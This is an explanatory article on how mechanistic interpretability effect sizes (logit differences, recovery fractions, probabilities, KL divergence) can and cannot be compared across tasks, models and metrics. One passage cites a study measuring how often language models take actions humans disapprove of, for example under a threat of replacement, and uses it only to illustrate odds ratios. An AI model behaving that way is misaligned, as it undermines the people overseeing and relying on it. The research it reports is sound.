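# Comparing interpretability effect sizes across tasks, models and metrics

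## What do interpretability effect sizes measure, and what does comparing them require?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by what happens inside the network. In its basic experiment, called an intervention, a researcher changes one part of the network or one part of its input, runs the network again and measures how much some output changes. The size of that change is the effect size. Papers report it as a change in the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words, as the share of a behaviour that an intervention restores, or as a faithfulness score for a proposed explanation.

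Readers want to use effect sizes like these to judge whether one component matters more than another, or whether a finding about a small model holds as strongly in a large one. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem and note that different methods use incompatible metrics. Following a single sentence through a model helps show where the incompatibility comes from.

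### From a prompt to a probability

The indirect object identification task tests whether a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (the receiver) and John is the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task to study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task has since become one of the most heavily used test cases in the field.

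GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current AI assistants. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers of the network. Each component computes an output from the stream's current contents and adds it to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components have added.

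Two kinds of component add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, at the last word of the prompt, "to", a head can put most of its attention weight on the position of "Mary" and add a vector derived from that position to the stream at "to". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block applies a nonlinear transformation to the stream at each position separately and adds the result at that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block.

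After the last layer the network rescales the vector at "to" and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A single logit means little, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, adding 1 to all of them leaves the output unchanged. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

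p(Mary) = exp(logit of Mary) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Dividing p(Mary) by p(John) cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(Mary) / p(John)] = logit of Mary − logit of John

The right-hand side is the logit difference. A logit difference of 4 means that Mary is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as John, however much probability goes to "the" or "them". Over 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model gives much of its probability to other continuations. If John and Mary were the only options, a logit difference of 3.56 would give Mary 97%. "Two-way probability" below means this restricted version, p(Mary) / [p(Mary) + p(John)], and the logit difference is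 its log-odds.

### Patching and ablation

To find the components that make the model favor "Mary" over "John", researchers compare the clean prompt with a corrupted version. One common version changes a single word to give "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the correct answer.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher stores the model's internal activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt to provide a baseline. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt while the researcher overwrites one component's output with its stored clean value. If the logit difference moves back towards its clean-run value, that component carries information that distinguishes the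 two prompts.

A patching effect carries information about the difference between the two prompts and possibly nothing else. A component that only makes names likely as the next word behaves the same way on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily. A different counterfactual prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, exposes a different set of components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

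Ablation starts from the clean run and removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant, so they used averages over prompts with three unrelated names instead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the choice of replacement value can change which of two equally sized circuits scores as more faithful.

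Even a well-chosen ablation measures only what the output loses after the rest of the network has compensated, which can be far less than the component's ordinary contribution. Wang and colleagues identified a group of heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had done little of this copying before took over.

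### Recovery fractions and circuit faithfulness

The plainest effect size for a patch is the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one. Most papers go a step further and divide by the whole gap between the two prompts:

recovery fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that the value can fall outside this range, because a patched run can overshoot the clean one or fall below the corrupted one, and that the fraction becomes very large when the clean and corrupted scores are close together.

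Circuit faithfulness applies similar arithmetic to a whole explanation. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, on some researcher's account, carries out the task. To test it on the John-and-Mary prompt, the researcher leaves the circuit running, ablates everything outside it and reads off the logit difference. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads whose mean logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, and they stated this as 87% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues use a different formula:

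faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Wang's percentage uses a logit difference of 0 as its floor, whereas the benchmark uses the empty circuit's score.

### Two models that both recover 80%

Suppose a researcher patches one head in each of two models, using the same clean and corrupted prompts. The numbers are invented.

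| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, clean | 4 | 10 |
| Logit difference, corrupted | −1 | 0 |
| Logit difference, patched | 3 | 8 |
| Gain from the patch, in logits | 4 | 8 |
| **Recovery in logits** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Two-way probability, clean | 98.2% | 99.995% |
| Two-way probability, corrupted | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Two-way probability, patched | 95.3% | 99.97% |
| Gain from the patch, in percentage points | 68 | 50 |
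| **Recovery in two-way probability** | **96%** | **99.9%** |

Which model the patch affected more depends on the metric. The gain in logits was twice as large in B as in A, but the recovery in logits was the same in both. The gain in probability was larger in A, at 68 percentage points compared with 50 in B, while the recovery in probability was slightly larger in B.

The disagreement comes from the shape of the softmax. A one-logit change moves the probability a lot near 50% but very little near 100%. Model A's patch stops one logit short of the clean run, which leaves the probability about 3 percentage points lower. Model B's patch stops two logits short, but the probability is only 0.03 percentage points lower. Researchers disagree over whether logits or probabilities are the better scale, but the table shows that a report of "80% recovered" is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity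 being measured.

### Zero point, unit and quantity

Comparing two effect sizes requires that they share a zero point, a unit and the quantity they estimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. Comparisons of interpretability scores also depend on where zero is set. Suppose the patched values in the table, 3 and 8, came from two circuits, with everything outside each circuit fixed at its value on the corrupted prompt. The benchmark's formula sets zero at the empty circuits' scores, −1 and 0, and both circuits are 80% faithful. Wang's convention divides by the full model's score alone, which makes them 75% and 80% faithful, so A and B no longer tie.

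Choosing a unit is harder. In both models, one more logit of difference multiplies the odds of Mary over John by e, about 2.7. But that logit is a larger share of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts in A, where the gap is 5 logits, than in B, where it is 10. The recovery fraction accounts for this by measuring the effect as a share of each model's own gap. It stays the same if all three scores double or shift by the same constant, which makes it useful for comparing models. However, it doesn't distinguish a strong preference from a faint one. A third model with logit differences of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 would also recover 80%, although it barely favors either name.

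Two effect sizes can also share a zero point and a unit but estimate different things. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines a reported score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a compressed version of itself by swapping internal values between images and checking whether the two still agreed. One compressed version agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct and both are called "fidelity", but they average over different distributions of interventions.

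The direction of a patch also affects the effect size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component that needs correct input from both of two heads. Patching the clean value of either head into the corrupted run restores nothing, because the other head is still wrong, so each head scores 0. Patching the corrupted value of either head into the clean run breaks the behaviour, so each head scores the full effect. If one correct head is enough, the pattern reverses. Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary, so a table that mixes the two directions compares measurements of different properties.

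Two patches can also have equal effects for different reasons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only one direction within a component's activations. Such a direction can combine two parts: one that differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output, and one that could influence the output but normally stays the same across both prompts. Patching along this direction changes the second part and flips the answer, as if the researcher had found where the model stores the feature. Makelov and colleagues produced this illusion on the indirect-object task, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit.

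Even a success rate can measure different things in different papers. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, Mueller and colleagues 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) 79.7%. Wang and colleagues count how often the model ranks the right name above the one wrong name. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its most likely continuation, and they use a different set of prompts.

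### Ranks, differences and ratios

How much of this matters depends on the claim. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information, and his scheme applies well to interpretability effect sizes.

A claim about ranks ("this head matters more than that one") has the weakest requirements, because ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves order. On a single prompt, the two-way probability always rises with the logit difference, so both metrics rank the heads the same way. Averaging over prompts can change this. Suppose the logit difference starts at 0 on each of two prompts. One head adds 2 on both prompts, while another adds 5 on one and nothing on the other. The second head has the larger average effect in logits (2.5 versus 2), but the first has the larger average effect in probability (38 percentage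 points versus 25).

Comparing differences, such as the gap between one pair of heads and the gap between another, requires a unit that stays constant along the scale. Logits have such a unit by construction if the quantity of interest is the odds between two answers, and probabilities have one if it is how often the model gives an answer.

Ratios also need a true zero. A raw logit difference of 8 does not mean twice the ability of a difference of 4. Effects can be compared as ratios because an effect is a difference between two runs, and an effect of zero means that nothing changed. Similarly, 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, but a warming of 20 degrees is twice a warming of 10. A report can therefore say that the patch moved model B's log-odds twice as far as model A's, but this does not show that the head is twice as important in B.

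### Four kinds of comparison

The easiest comparison is between two components in one model on one task. The prompts, metric and denominator are the same, so the two effects share a zero and a unit. Compensation by backup heads and noise can still affect the comparison. Asiaee measured the recovery of five circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ranging from 3 heads to 13, and all fell between 0.959 and 0.972. The 3-head circuit scored slightly higher than the 7-head one (0.964 versus 0.959), but each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.005, so these results don't show which circuit recovers more.

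Comparing effect sizes across tasks is risky even within one model. Each task has its own corrupted prompts, wrong answers and gap between the model's results on the original and corrupted prompts, and the model may barely be able to do one of the tasks. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-2 small correctly completes 92% of the indirect-object prompts, 6% of a set of simple multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems. A recovery fraction for addition in that model would divide by a gap that may be close to zero.

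When different models are compared on one task, the prompts can stay fixed, but nearly everything else changes, including vocabulary, depth, the typical size of the logits, and how much backup components compensate for ablated ones. A larger model doesn't necessarily score higher. On the same benchmark's indirect-object prompts, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scores 99%, while Llama-3.1 with 8 billion scores 71%.

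The last kind of comparison is between results in different metrics, such as a recovery fraction in logits from one paper and one in probability from another. No table can convert between them, because the same recovery in logits can correspond to different recoveries in probability. For models A and B, 80% in logits corresponds to 96% and 99.9% in two-way probability. For a model with a clean logit difference of 1, a corrupted one of −9 and a patched one of −1, it corresponds to 37%. Converting between the metrics requires the clean, corrupted and patched scores for each prompt.

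## Should effects be measured in logits or in probabilities?

The choice of metric can change which part of a network looks important. A logit difference is suited to measuring what a component contributes to the model's computation, and a probability to measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference for activation patching, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but other researchers have argued for log-odds, for probabilities, or for reporting several metrics together.

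### The same shift from different starting points

If x is the logit difference between Mary and John, the two-way probability of Mary is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Differentiating gives the slope, which is how fast the probability changes as x grows:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference is 0.25 when the probability is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.018 at 98.2%. A small increase in the logit difference therefore raises the probability about 14 times as much at 50% as at 98.2%.

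The same pattern holds for larger shifts. The table shows the effect of a +2 logit shift from four starting points. It includes the log-probability, log p, another common metric, whose slope with respect to the logit is 1 − p.

| Starting log-odds | Probability, before and after | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Top-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% → 11.9% | 10.1 points | 1.89 | wrong both times |
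| −1 | 26.9% → 73.1% | 46.2 points | 1.00 | wrong, then right |
| 0 | 50% → 88.1% | 38.1 points | 0.57 | tied, then right |
| 4 | 98.2% → 99.8% | 1.6 points | 0.02 | right both times |

When a probability is near 0% or 100%, changing the logit barely affects it. The log-probability still changes substantially near 0% but, like the probability, barely changes near 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

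### Why contributions add up in logits

The main argument for the logit difference comes from the architecture. Because the final vector in the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, r₁ + r₂ + …, the logit difference is also a sum, apart from a constant:

logit difference = (w_Mary − w_John) · (r₁ + r₂ + …) / s

where s is the factor that rescales the final vector, and w_Mary and w_John are the two names' columns in the matrix that produces the logits. Each component has its own term in the sum.

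Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice. On the John-and-Mary prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on the two-way probability can range from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points, depending on what the other components contribute. The change in probability is therefore a poor description of the component, which does the same thing every time.

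The additivity is only approximate. The factor s depends on the whole vector, so changing one component also rescales the contributions of the others slightly. Later components can also change their outputs when earlier ones change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, measured how close effects are to additive in Meta's Llama-2 chat models. They told the models to complete a factual statement truthfully without using a forbidden word, which was sometimes the right answer. They split the final vector of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components and replaced some with their values from prompts that forbade the right answer. If the effects were additive, replacing several components together would change the log-odds of the right answer by the sum of their separate effects.

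The sum fell short of the joint effect. The two were close for small numbers of components, and they matched better in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models than in the smallest one. The replacement took place in the final sum, where it could not affect later components, so the shortfall must come from the rescaling and the softmax. An ordinary patch, made earlier in the network, would also include the resulting changes in later components.

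### Components that lower the right answer

Probabilities can also hide the effects of components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task has two such heads, called negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. If the corrupted prompt already leaves that name with almost no probability, patching in the clean output of one of these heads can barely reduce the probability further, because it cannot fall below zero.

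Zhang and Nanda found a case where measuring effects in probabilities missed a head. They patched each of the model's 144 attention heads on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Their corrupted prompts replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. No head could lower that by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two negative heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, while measuring the logit difference detected both.

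A stronger corruption, which replaced the names with three unrelated ones, lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Neither negative head was then detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference. Under a milder corruption that left the original answer at 0.13, both heads were detectable by probability. Two studies that report effects in probability could therefore disagree about whether a head is harmful only because their corrupted prompts left the original answer with different amounts of probability to lose.

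### What a logit difference leaves out

A logit difference depends on only two tokens, so it does not change when a component raises the logits of all names equally. This is useful because such a component does nothing to distinguish Mary from John, but the component may still greatly affect what the model writes. On a prompt with GPT-2 small's average probabilities, 49% for Mary and about 1.4% for John, a component that added 1 to both logits would raise Mary to 71% and leave the logit difference unchanged.

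Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a case where the tokens outside the comparison were informative. They studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions, including some with options labelled Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D. In two of the models, the intermediate layers sometimes gave high logits to A, B, C and D before a late layer switched to the labels in the prompt. A logit difference between Q and Z would not have shown this.

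A patch can also raise the logit difference without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted model usually puts high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately tends to lower that probability. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that made all tokens equally likely would bring it to 0, a 50% recovery, even though the model would favor neither answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell.

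A logit difference also depends on which wrong answer is used. Suppose a patch on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes European cities more likely, adding 2 to the logits of both Paris and Rome but nothing to that of Beijing. The effect on the logit difference is 0 if the wrong answer is Rome and 2 if it is Beijing. The first number measures the effect on which European city the model chooses, and the second measures the effect on whether it chooses a European city at all. Two logit differences are comparable only if their wrong answers play the same role.

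### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda's experiment on fact recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, shows most clearly how much the choice of metric can matter. Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve a fact when the model processes the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested whether this token still stood out under other metrics and corruptions.

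The experiment used 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). On average, the model gave the correct token a probability of 49% and a logit 6.85 higher than that of the other prompt's answer.

They corrupted the prompts in two ways. Token replacement replaced the subject with the one from the paired prompt, and Gaussian noise added large random numbers to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. Noise produces no alternative answer, so they used the wrong answer from the replacement pair to calculate the logit difference.

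In each patched run, they restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at one token position. They repeated this across layers and positions, then summed the effects over all layers at each position. The figures below divide the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. A value above 1 means the last subject token had the larger total effect.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
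|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Each ratio compares the effects at two positions in the prompt under one metric, so the 4.33 is not a comparison between probability and another unit. With token replacement, the effect is larger at the last subject token under both metrics, by a wide margin in probability and a small one in logits. With noise, which position has the larger effect depends on the metric. Switching metrics changed the ratio by a factor of 3.5 under replacement and 2.3 under noise, while switching between replacement and noise changed it by a factor of 2.5 in probability and 1.6 in logits.

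The shape of the softmax is a likely explanation. Suppose the right answer starts at log-odds of −4 on the corrupted prompt, and that patching one position adds 2 while patching another adds 4. The second effect is twice the first in logits, but in probability the gains are 10 and 48 percentage points, so the second is almost five times the first. Heimersheim and Nanda write that probabilities tend to make patching plots look too sharp, because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress the rest.

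The pattern held for other numbers of adjacent layers and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. But the experiment doesn't establish which metric is right, since nobody knows independently how much each position contributes. It does show that "the last subject token matters four times as much" is a claim about probabilities under one corruption method. Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability, mainly because it can miss negative components. They also recommend token replacement over noise, because they suspect noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce.

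### Log-odds without a chosen wrong answer

Some tasks have no obvious wrong answer to subtract. When Llama-2 may not say "California", many other words could take its place. Wang and colleagues therefore used the log-odds of the right answer against every other token combined. They proved that this keeps the main advantage of logits. If a token has logit x and the exponentials of all the other logits sum to S, then

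p = e^x / (e^x + S), so log [p / (1 − p)] = x − log S

Adding c to x, with the other logits fixed, raises the log-odds by exactly c.

They also argue that probability hides large changes near certainty. Moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. This change matters for explaining the mechanism because it requires a large change in the model's activations. Its practical importance depends on how often the model is used. Errors fall from one in a hundred to one in a million, which a user who asks one question would hardly notice, but a company that runs the model a million times a day would see errors fall from 10,000 a day to one.

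However, log-odds against the whole vocabulary are less selective than the logit difference. The component that raised Mary's probability from 49% to 71% by boosting both names would add 0.95 to Mary's log-odds without changing the logit difference.

The argument for log-odds also applies to how often a model does something. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how changes to a simulated workplace affect how often language models take actions that humans would disapprove of. The study varied 12 factors, such as a threat to replace the model, across 23 models and 11 settings, and reported effects as odds ratios, meaning the odds of the action after a change divided by the odds before it. The logarithm of an odds ratio is the change in log-odds.

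A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a much larger relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds, so these changes are about equal when measured by odds ratio.

This argument is weaker than the one from architecture, because a rate of bad behaviour over many long conversations is not the softmax of a single logit. Nothing in the network guarantees that influences on that rate add up in log-odds. Both four-point rises also mean four more incidents per hundred runs for whoever has to deal with them. It makes more sense to use odds ratios to study what drives a behaviour and percentage points to estimate how much harm it will do.

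The logarithm is an important part of the proposal. In arithmetic experiments on GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from an earlier study that divides the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. With token replacement, the probability in the corrupted run was usually tiny, so dividing by it exaggerated the differences between layers and produced an extreme peak.

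### The case for probabilities

Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities. They use logits because these reflect each component's additive contribution and reveal components that lower an answer's logit. Probabilities show how likely an answer is relative to the whole vocabulary, which determines what the model will write. They also put models with different logit scales on a common range from 0 to 1, and they separate a change specific to the answer from one that affects every token. The single logits that Wiegreffe and colleagues plot don't separate these changes, but a logit difference already cancels any change that is the same for all tokens.

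In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for the probability difference, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. They use it alongside the logit difference in a circuit-finding method that ranks components across twelve tasks. They describe it as "more directly comparable across prompts" than the logit difference, because it always lies between −1 and 1 and the answers' total probability can vary between prompts.

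Some algebra shows what this comparison involves. If m is the total probability of the two answers and x is their logit difference, then

probability difference = m × (e^x − 1) / (e^x + 1)

The probability difference between two answers depends on their combined probability and on how that probability is split between them. The logit difference depends only on the split. Suppose a model gives Paris 49% and Rome 1% on one prompt, and Paris 4.9% and Rome 0.1% on another. The logit difference is 3.9 on both prompts, but the probability difference is 0.48 on the first and 0.048 on the second.

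The probability difference is the better basis for comparing how much more often models will say "Paris" than "Rome", because it accounts for how often they will say something else. It is less suited to comparing how well models distinguish the two cities, because it also depends on the probability of other answers, which is irrelevant to that question. Although the probability difference always lies between -1 and 1, a change of 0.05 can come from a slight shift in preference between the cities on one prompt and a large shift on another.

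Probabilities have a clearer advantage when many answers are correct. In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and any number above 45 is correct. Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the valid numbers and subtract those of the invalid ones. They do the same for a grammar task with about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs. For such tasks, they treat a logit difference between two tokens as an approximation.

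Summing logits can produce a score that changes even when the model's output does not. Zhang and Nanda scored the greater-than task as the sum of the logits of later years minus the sum of the logits of earlier ones. For 1745, there are 54 two-digit numbers above 45 and 45 below it, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 9 without changing the model's output. The logarithm of the ratio of total valid to total invalid probability avoids this problem and keeps the result in log-odds.

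### KL divergence and accuracy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output with its output on the clean prompt:

KL = sum over all tokens of p_clean × log (p_clean / p_patched)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It covers the entire vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose a wrong answer to compare against. A circuit that leaves out negative heads can look better than the full model because its logit difference is higher, but KL divergence counts that excess as an error.

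KL divergence doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 60% in the clean run. A patched run that gives it 50% has a KL divergence of 0.020, and one that gives it 70% has 0.023. The scores are almost the same, although the first patched run does worse than the clean run and the second does better. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the metric also tracks changes that have nothing to do with the task.

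KL divergence also doesn't reliably detect negative components. Zhang and Nanda found both negative name movers with it when they corrupted only the second "John". When they corrupted the first two names instead, KL divergence and probability missed both heads, and only the logit difference found them.

Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first, is the easiest metric to interpret and the worst for dividing credit between components. Suppose the logit difference is −5 on a corrupted prompt, and patching each of three heads adds 2. Patching any one head leaves the answer wrong, so each appears to have no effect. If a researcher patches them one after another, the logit difference rises from −5 to −3, −1 and then 1. Accuracy changes only at the last step, so the whole effect appears to come from whichever head is patched last.

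Heimersheim and Nanda show the metrics diverging when GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 and is otherwise insensitive to the patches. Near layer 17, a modest increase in logit difference produces a jump in probability, which then levels off. Someone looking for the layer where the model computes the answer could choose different layers from the same data, depending on the metric.

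They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished explanation, when researchers want to check that the model still gets the answer right. For exploring, they advise calculating several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when these disagree. Extra metrics take little compute once the model has run.

Agreement between metrics is also informative. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, Zhang and Nanda used token replacement and detected seven combinations of head and position with the logit difference, three with KL divergence and two with probability. The two heads that all three metrics identified were the ones earlier work had found to copy the answer directly.

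### Averaging over prompts

Papers usually report an average over many prompts, and the result depends on whether they average before or after converting between log-odds and probabilities. Suppose a patch adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of the right answer on each of two prompts, a hard one that starts at −3 and an easy one that starts at +3.

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt | Mean probability | Log-odds of the mean |
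|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.7% | 95.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| After | 26.9% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| **Change** | **22.2 points** | **4.1 points** | **13.1 points** | **0.54** |

The effect is 2 logits on each prompt, but the log-odds of the mean probability rise by only 0.54. These changes correspond to odds ratios of 7.4 and 1.7.

Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. In *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026) explain it for medical trials. If subgroups of patients start with different risks, a drug can have the same odds ratio in every subgroup and a different one in the trial as a whole, even with no confounding. They call the effect within a subgroup conditional and the effect for the whole population marginal. Differences in probability are collapsible, which means the effect for the population is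 the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by subgroup size. In the table, 13.1 is the average of 22.2 and 4.1.

Averaging probabilities before converting them to log-odds can create a false difference between two models. Suppose model A starts at log-odds of 0 on both prompts, model B starts at −3 on one and +3 on the other, and a patch adds 2 to the log-odds in every case. Both models start with a mean probability of 50%, and the patch raises it to 88% in A and 63% in B. Converting these means to log-odds gives effects of 2 and 0.54, so a researcher might conclude that the patch works almost four times as well in A. The models differ only in that one prompt is much harder than the other for B.

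Reporting percentage points wouldn't remove the difference, because the mean gains are 38 points in A and 13 in B. These figures accurately describe how much each model's behaviour changed on these prompts, but they would not carry over to an easier or harder set. Jansen and colleagues also note that applying a difference in probability to a new baseline can give an impossible result. For example, adding A's 38 points to a prompt that starts at 98% would give 136%.

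Averaging the change in log-odds across prompts gives 2 for both models. *Forbidden Facts*, by Wang and colleagues, also takes the change on each pair of prompts before averaging, as does a mean logit difference. The mean log-odds should not be converted back through the softmax, however, because the result is not the mean probability. Model B's mean log-odds rises from 0 to 2, which converts to 88%, but its actual mean probability after the change is 63%. Behaviour on a new set of prompts can be predicted with the method that Jansen and colleagues recommend for patients, which here means applying the effect to each prompt's starting log-odds, converting each result to a probability, and then averaging.

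Averaging log-odds requires a probability for each prompt. If a researcher has only recorded one success or failure per prompt, the log-odds can't be averaged, because each would be plus or minus infinity. Järviniemi and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression, a statistical model in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an action. When they combine data, they give every pairing of a model and a setting its own starting level, so differences between these levels don't distort the estimated effects.

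Järviniemi and colleagues also varied details within each setting, such as how specific the instructions were, but their main regression leaves these out. If these details change how often a model misbehaves, the estimated odds ratios will be closer to 1 than the odds ratio under any fixed set of instructions, by an amount that can differ between models.

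## Does a logit difference mean the same thing in different models and vocabularies?

A logit difference of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1 between the two tokens in every language model. Neither the size of the vocabulary nor a constant added to every logit changes this.

That constant can be far larger than the effect being measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much the log-odds between two answers change when one prompt replaces another. In Pythia-160m, a small model from EleutherAI, the logits were near 840, but the typical change in log-odds was about 4. If the constant changed by 1% between two runs, a single token's logit would move by about 8, twice the effect, while the logit difference would stay the same.

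Logit differences from different models are comparable as measures of odds. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that, such as that a head matters more in one model than in another. Such conclusions depend on how large logit differences usually are in each model.

### The same model with larger logits

In a hypothetical model, the logit for Mary is 2 higher than the logit for John, and only 1 higher after a researcher ablates a head. The table compares this model with two copies, one with every logit halved and one with every logit tripled.

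| | Halved | Original | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, before and after ablation | 1 → 0.5 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 3 |
| Effect in logits | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Two-way probability | 73.1% → 62.2% | 88.1% → 73.1% | 99.8% → 95.3% |
| Effect in percentage points | 10.9 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| **Share of the logit difference lost** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

All three models rank every token in the same order, so they produce identical text if they always output the top token. Ranking the heads by their effect on the logit difference also gives the same order in each model. But this head's effect is six times as large in the tripled model as in the halved one.

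Wiegreffe and colleagues also report probabilities, partly because of this problem. That doesn't solve it, because an effect in probability also depends on the scale. Here the effect in probability is largest in the middle column.

Changing a model's sampling temperature rescales its logits, because sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax. The ratio of 55 holds at the default temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same model would sample the first token about 3,000 times as often as the second.

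### How much sharpness varies

A model is sharper than another if its logits separate likely tokens from unlikely ones by wider margins. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, measured this in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran each model over ten books, sorted the 2,000 highest logits at each position, and found that these fall almost linearly with the logarithm of their rank:

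logit at rank r ≈ μ − α log r

The slope α measures sharpness. Its average ranged from 1.41 to 1.70 across the ten models, which puts the top token 3.3 logits above the tenth in the least sharp model and 3.9 above it in the sharpest. Both extremes come from families with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens (GPT-2 and Pythia), so vocabulary size can't explain the range. Within each model, the slope also varied from book to book, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.27.

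By this measure, the ten models differ in scale by only about 20%. But the slope is an imperfect guide to how firmly a model prefers one answer to another. It depends on 2,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely, and its correlation with the prediction's uncertainty (entropy) was only −0.33.

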